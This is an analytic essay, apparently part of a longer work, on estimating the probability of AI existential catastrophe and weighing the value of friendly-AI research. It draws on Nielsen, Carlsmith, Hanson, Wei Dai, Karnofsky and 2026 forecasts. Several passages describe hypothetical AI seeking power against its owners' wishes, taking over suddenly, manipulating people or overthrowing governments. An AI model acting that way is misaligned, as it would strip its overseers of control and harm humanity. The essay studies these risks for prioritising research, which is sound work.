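Around 2010 the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, suggested a way to estimate the chance of an upheaval for which people have no track record. He split it into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years (A), those computers quickly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). Since C needs B and B needs A:

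p(C) = p(C given B) × p(B given A) × p(A)

He then asked how low or high a reasonable estimate could be at each step. Someone who gives A a 1 per cent chance implicitly claims to know why human-level AI is nearly impossible, and he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to know that. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who felt certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. His widest ranges were 10 to 90 per cent for A and B and 20 to 90 per cent for C, which multiply to give a range of 0.2 to just over 70 per cent. More moderate ranges gave roughly 1 to 50 per cent.

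One reader complained that this method would give a respectable probability to any claim that nobody could check. Nielsen answered that ignorance is not always so complete. For example, a teapot in orbit around Saturn is extremely unlikely because few spacecraft have gone there, and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. This is a good answer, but his result still measures how little people knew rather than how likely the event was. He also ends his chain at a transformed world, without asking whether the AI's values decide what that world is like.

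In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
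| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some AI in use does seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

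The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the original numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

His reasons for doubting the fifth premise resemble the hopes of people who expect gradual progress. A trillion-dollar disaster would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina but would still be very far from ending human control. Disasters on that scale might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power.

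Carlsmith estimates the probability of a disaster, but the value of research depends on how much it would change the probabilities of his premises. If research lowered the third probability from 40 to 39 per cent without changing the others, the risk would fall by about 0.13 percentage points. For someone whose estimates multiply to 40 per cent, the same proportional reduction would lower the risk by one percentage point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as claims closer to what researchers can test, such as whether an AI can distinguish training from use.

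### Too many steps and too few routes

Long chains of steps tend to produce low probabilities. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent. If someone splits each step in two and again estimates 80 per cent for every part, the answer drops to 7 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. A reader made this complaint about Nielsen's method, and Nielsen replied that splitting a step cannot change its probability. That is mathematically true, but people then have to raise their estimates for the smaller steps (to about 89 per cent here), and those who are reluctant to sound confident may not do so.

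It is also hard to estimate a step's probability while assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. Anyone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to picture a world in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. Someone who forgot this and wrote 10 per cent instead of 40 would get a total of 1.3 per cent rather than about 5. Carlsmith also got about 5 per cent from a version with only three premises, but he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence. Using fewer steps can also mislead, because a single overall guess can hide several conditions that must all be met.

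A chain also describes only one route to the outcome. One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that AI no smarter than people could still transform the world, because people can copy software quickly and run it faster. Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, since someone might, for example, build dangerous AI out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit his premises.

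That addition does not cover a gradual loss of control to obedient AI, in which no system seeks power against its owner's wishes. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5 per cent and sees a separate 10 per cent chance of disaster from such a loss of control should put the total at 15 per cent.

### What forecasters expect now

Nielsen allowed a century and Carlsmith about fifty years, but several prominent forecasts now concern the next few years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He uses AGI to mean AI with a broad range of human-level mental abilities.

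Two other researchers discussed a faster and more dangerous development on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

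Christiano is more alarmed than he was in 2019, when he thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. The 50 per cent figure measures something different from the 2019 figure, so comparing them does not show exactly how much his view has changed.

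None of these forecasts gives the probability of a friendliness-needing event. AGI could exist while people still had the power to correct it, and an AI able to overthrow a government might have good values without special effort. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well vastly more powerful AI would treat people, and about how reassuring the decent behaviour of present models is.

Suppose, for illustration, that every intelligence explosion led to the sudden takeover in the example. The takeover's contribution would be 0.00009 using Erdil's 20 per cent and 0.000225, two and a half times as much, using 50 per cent. Estimates of Δv could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so disagreement about whether the research works may matter more than disagreement about the date.

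The forecasters are also an unusual group. Carlsmith noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it. Surveys of AI researchers reach a wider group, but the answers depend on the wording. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson pointed out that researchers expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. He found the two answers hard to reconcile, because employers would presumably use computers that could do everything more cheaply.

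### Should the work wait?

Even if such an event is likely, that may not justify starting friendly AI research now. In 2017 Hanson wrote that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk. In that scenario, a single AI could take over with almost no warning, so people would have to do all their safety work beforehand. Otherwise he saw good reasons to wait, since later researchers will know more and money invested now will pay for more work then.

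He said in the 2019 interview that the choice depends on how lumpy progress is. Suppose human-level AI is two hundred years away on average. If it depends on one unpredictable discovery, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, which he thought was high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will almost certainly not arrive next year, and people will see it coming. He thought the history of innovation supported the second picture. Even the best locomotives since about 1800 improved mostly in small steps, with a few larger jumps.

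Hanson thought AI was at least a century away. He compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to build a field to study nuclear war. He also worried that early warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones. He thought a few people could keep watch in the meantime.

Wei Dai, in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, replied with four reasons that don't require one AI to take over:

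- Human property rights may not survive a large difference in ability, even if many AIs share the power.
- Good values and protection against drift may make AI more expensive to design and run, so friendly AI could struggle to catch up if other AI arrived first.
- AI may take over most of the economy slowly by its own standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligence may arrive soon after people see how hard the problem is, and could manipulate anyone who had no equally capable AI to protect them.

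The point about property rights raises the stakes, but people could accept it and still wait for a clear warning. The other three are reasons to start sooner, because each describes something that may become much harder, or impossible to finish in time, after the warning. If the research takes twenty years and the warning comes ten years before the event, people have to start ten years before the warning. They won't know when the warning will come, so they would be wise to start early.

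A commenter who favoured waiting replied that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not time. Others doubted that fifty mediocre physicists could have replaced Einstein, or that fifty Einsteins would have found general relativity fifty times faster. One guessed that the output of a programming project equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, ten people working for ten years produce as much as ten billion people working for one year.

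But if the problem needs a single breakthrough, many teams can search for it at once. If a hundred independent teams each have a 1 per cent chance of success per year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within a year. One team working alone would need a century to have the same chance. Friendly AI research probably contains problems of both kinds, so a late rush could solve some of them and leave others unfinished.

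AI systems could make a late rush of friendly AI research more effective by doing some of it. The agents that Chen and colleagues used found good fixes for known faults that already had tests. Christiano hopes that AI will solve the alignment problem during an intelligence explosion, though he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Someone would have to check whether the AI's solution was sound, and people can start learning how to do that now.

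Waiting has also become harder to defend because Hanson's timeline of a century now looks far too long. Erdil, the more cautious forecaster in the podcast debate, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Hanson said that people should build up a field when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time until it will be used. If building this field takes ten or fifteen years, his rule now favours starting.

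His argument still affects which research to do first. Suppose a gradual transition gave so much warning that later funders would pay for nine-tenths of what today's research would achieve. In that case, today's research would add a Δv of only 0.0001, and its gain would fall from 0.00016 to 0.000016. That is less than the gain of 0.0000225 in a sudden takeover, where no later funding would arrive. Preparing for a sudden takeover could therefore deserve much of today's effort even if the chance of one is small.

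Wei Dai doubted that saving money for later would achieve much, because plenty of funders would appear once the danger was obvious, but skilled researchers would still be scarce. Postponing research also does nothing to increase the number of researchers.

### Would the theory have helped?

In 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but doubted that the Institute's theory would help.

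He imagined that the Institute had a formal argument that its AI would be friendly, and that 100 extremely intelligent people with relevant experience had checked it. He still put the chance of an outcome as bad as unfriendly AI above 90 per cent, because complicated plans usually fail without feedback and this one would stake the world on an untested theory. He quoted Wei Dai's comment comparing the problem with cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers still discover that a proof of security was wrong or relied on a bad definition of security.

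In the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a defender of the Institute replied that not trying would be even worse. The arithmetic supports this limited claim. If careful design gave an 8 per cent chance of good values and carelessness gave 1 per cent, the design gap would be 0.07, which is small compared with 1 but 140 times the Δv for a sudden takeover in the example.

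Another participant worried that a failed attempt at friendliness might produce a future worse than human extinction. An AI with no interest in people might kill them, while one that cared about them in a badly mistaken way might keep them alive in misery. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the terrible future −1. If trying to make AI friendly adds 7 percentage points to the chance of the good future and 3 to the chance of the terrible one, the attempt has an expected value of 0.04. If the terrible future counts as −3, the expected value falls to −0.02, and trying does more harm than good. Nobody in the thread had evidence for such probabilities, but a formula with only good and bad outcomes leaves out this danger.

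Karnofsky also thought the Institute was preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He distinguished between tools, which only recommend a plan, as mapping software does, and agents, which carry out their own best plan. He expected general AI to work as a tool by default, and to help so much with safety that people would no longer need the earlier theory. He added that anyone reckless enough to launch an agent in a race for power would probably not slow down to use the theory.

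Companies now use agents for much of their own research, so he was wrong about the default. His point about reckless developers still matters, because research changes an AI's values only if the AI's developers use that research. If a method would raise the chance of good values by 0.02, but the decisive project has only a one in ten chance of adopting it, Δv is 0.002.

Karnofsky saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsense. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He was largely right about the theory, since companies now shape an AI's character with examples and written principles instead of programming a goal and proving it safe. The distinction has lasted better, since experimenters now study a practical version of it when they test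 whether a model's goal is honesty or its grader's approval.

Someone who still accepts his 90 per cent should divide the total gain in the example by ten, leaving about 0.00002. Whether that gain is worth paying for depends on the cost and on what else the money could fund.

Yudkowsky's own pessimism now raises a similar doubt. In an August debate recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, a typical research project would be worth little even if a friendliness-needing event were almost certain.

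### Research that also speeds up AI

Safety research can bring the danger closer if it also helps people build more powerful AI. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) models this as a race between two amounts of unfinished research. F is the amount still needed to build friendly AI, and G is the amount still needed to build general AI of any kind. The AI is friendly if people finish F before G, and unfriendly otherwise.

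Suppose F is 2,000 units and G is 200. Friendly AI then needs ten units of progress for every unit of general progress, so a project helps only if it produces more than ten units of F for each unit of G that it gives away. Gooen and Shovelain compare three imaginary projects:

| Project | Friendly AI research per unit of general AI research | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a rat | 6 | Harmful |
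| A mathematics paper | 11 | Helpful |
| Technical advocacy for friendly AI | 14 | Helpful |

The rat simulation contributes real safety research but still makes matters worse. It leaves 1,994 units of F and 199 of G, so friendly AI now needs slightly more than ten units for each unit of general progress.

A group trying to finish F before general AI arrives also faces a deadline. If the rest of the world completes 20 units of G a year, general AI is ten years away, and the group must complete more than 200 units of F a year. If the group's own work also contributes 2 units of G a year, general AI is about nine years away, and the group must complete more than 220 units of F a year.

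Patel credits Christiano with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Such methods gave developers more control over AI, but they also made AI easier to sell, which gave companies a reason to build more of it.

In the discussion below the model, one of its defenders said its most controversial assumption was that whichever people finished first, the safety work or general AI, would determine the AI's values, and hoped this was false. If people have years to study and correct general AI after building it, they can still finish the safety work. The model therefore fits a sudden takeover much better than a gradual transition.

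Another commenter thought that friendly AI might be mostly an ordinary AI problem. If researchers found a safe way to use a learning method, every improvement in that method would help friendly AI too. Gooen and Shovelain also suggest that safety groups could share risky results privately and begin with projects that leak little. Private sharing becomes less reliable as the secrets become more valuable.

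### Relying on tiny probabilities

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over seems justified even if the stranger is almost certainly lying. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can end up giving everything to whoever promises the most. Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people associated with the Institute also rejected the argument.

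The probability of the event is not tiny on most of the estimates above. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is far higher than the risks people routinely insure against. The small number in the formula is Δv, and a small Δv is normal for one project in a large joint effort. If a thousand equally useful projects together raised the chance of good values by 0.05, each would contribute only 0.00005, but cancelling them all for that reason would be a mistake.

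This reply requires evidence that the joint effort works. Experiments such as those by Kutasov and colleagues provide some, but only for AI that people can still correct. Early work is especially hard to judge. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, the investor Jaan Tallinn suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody could assess their exact value without knowing when people would need them, and Karnofsky said this was exactly his concern.

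Uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms is a more serious problem than a small effect. Suppose a funder thinks a project is equally likely to raise the chance of good values by 0.001 or, by speeding up AI, to lower it by 0.0009. The expected Δv is only 0.00005, and it becomes negative if the possible harm is 0.0011 instead. In that case, the more likely the event is, the worse it would be to fund the project.
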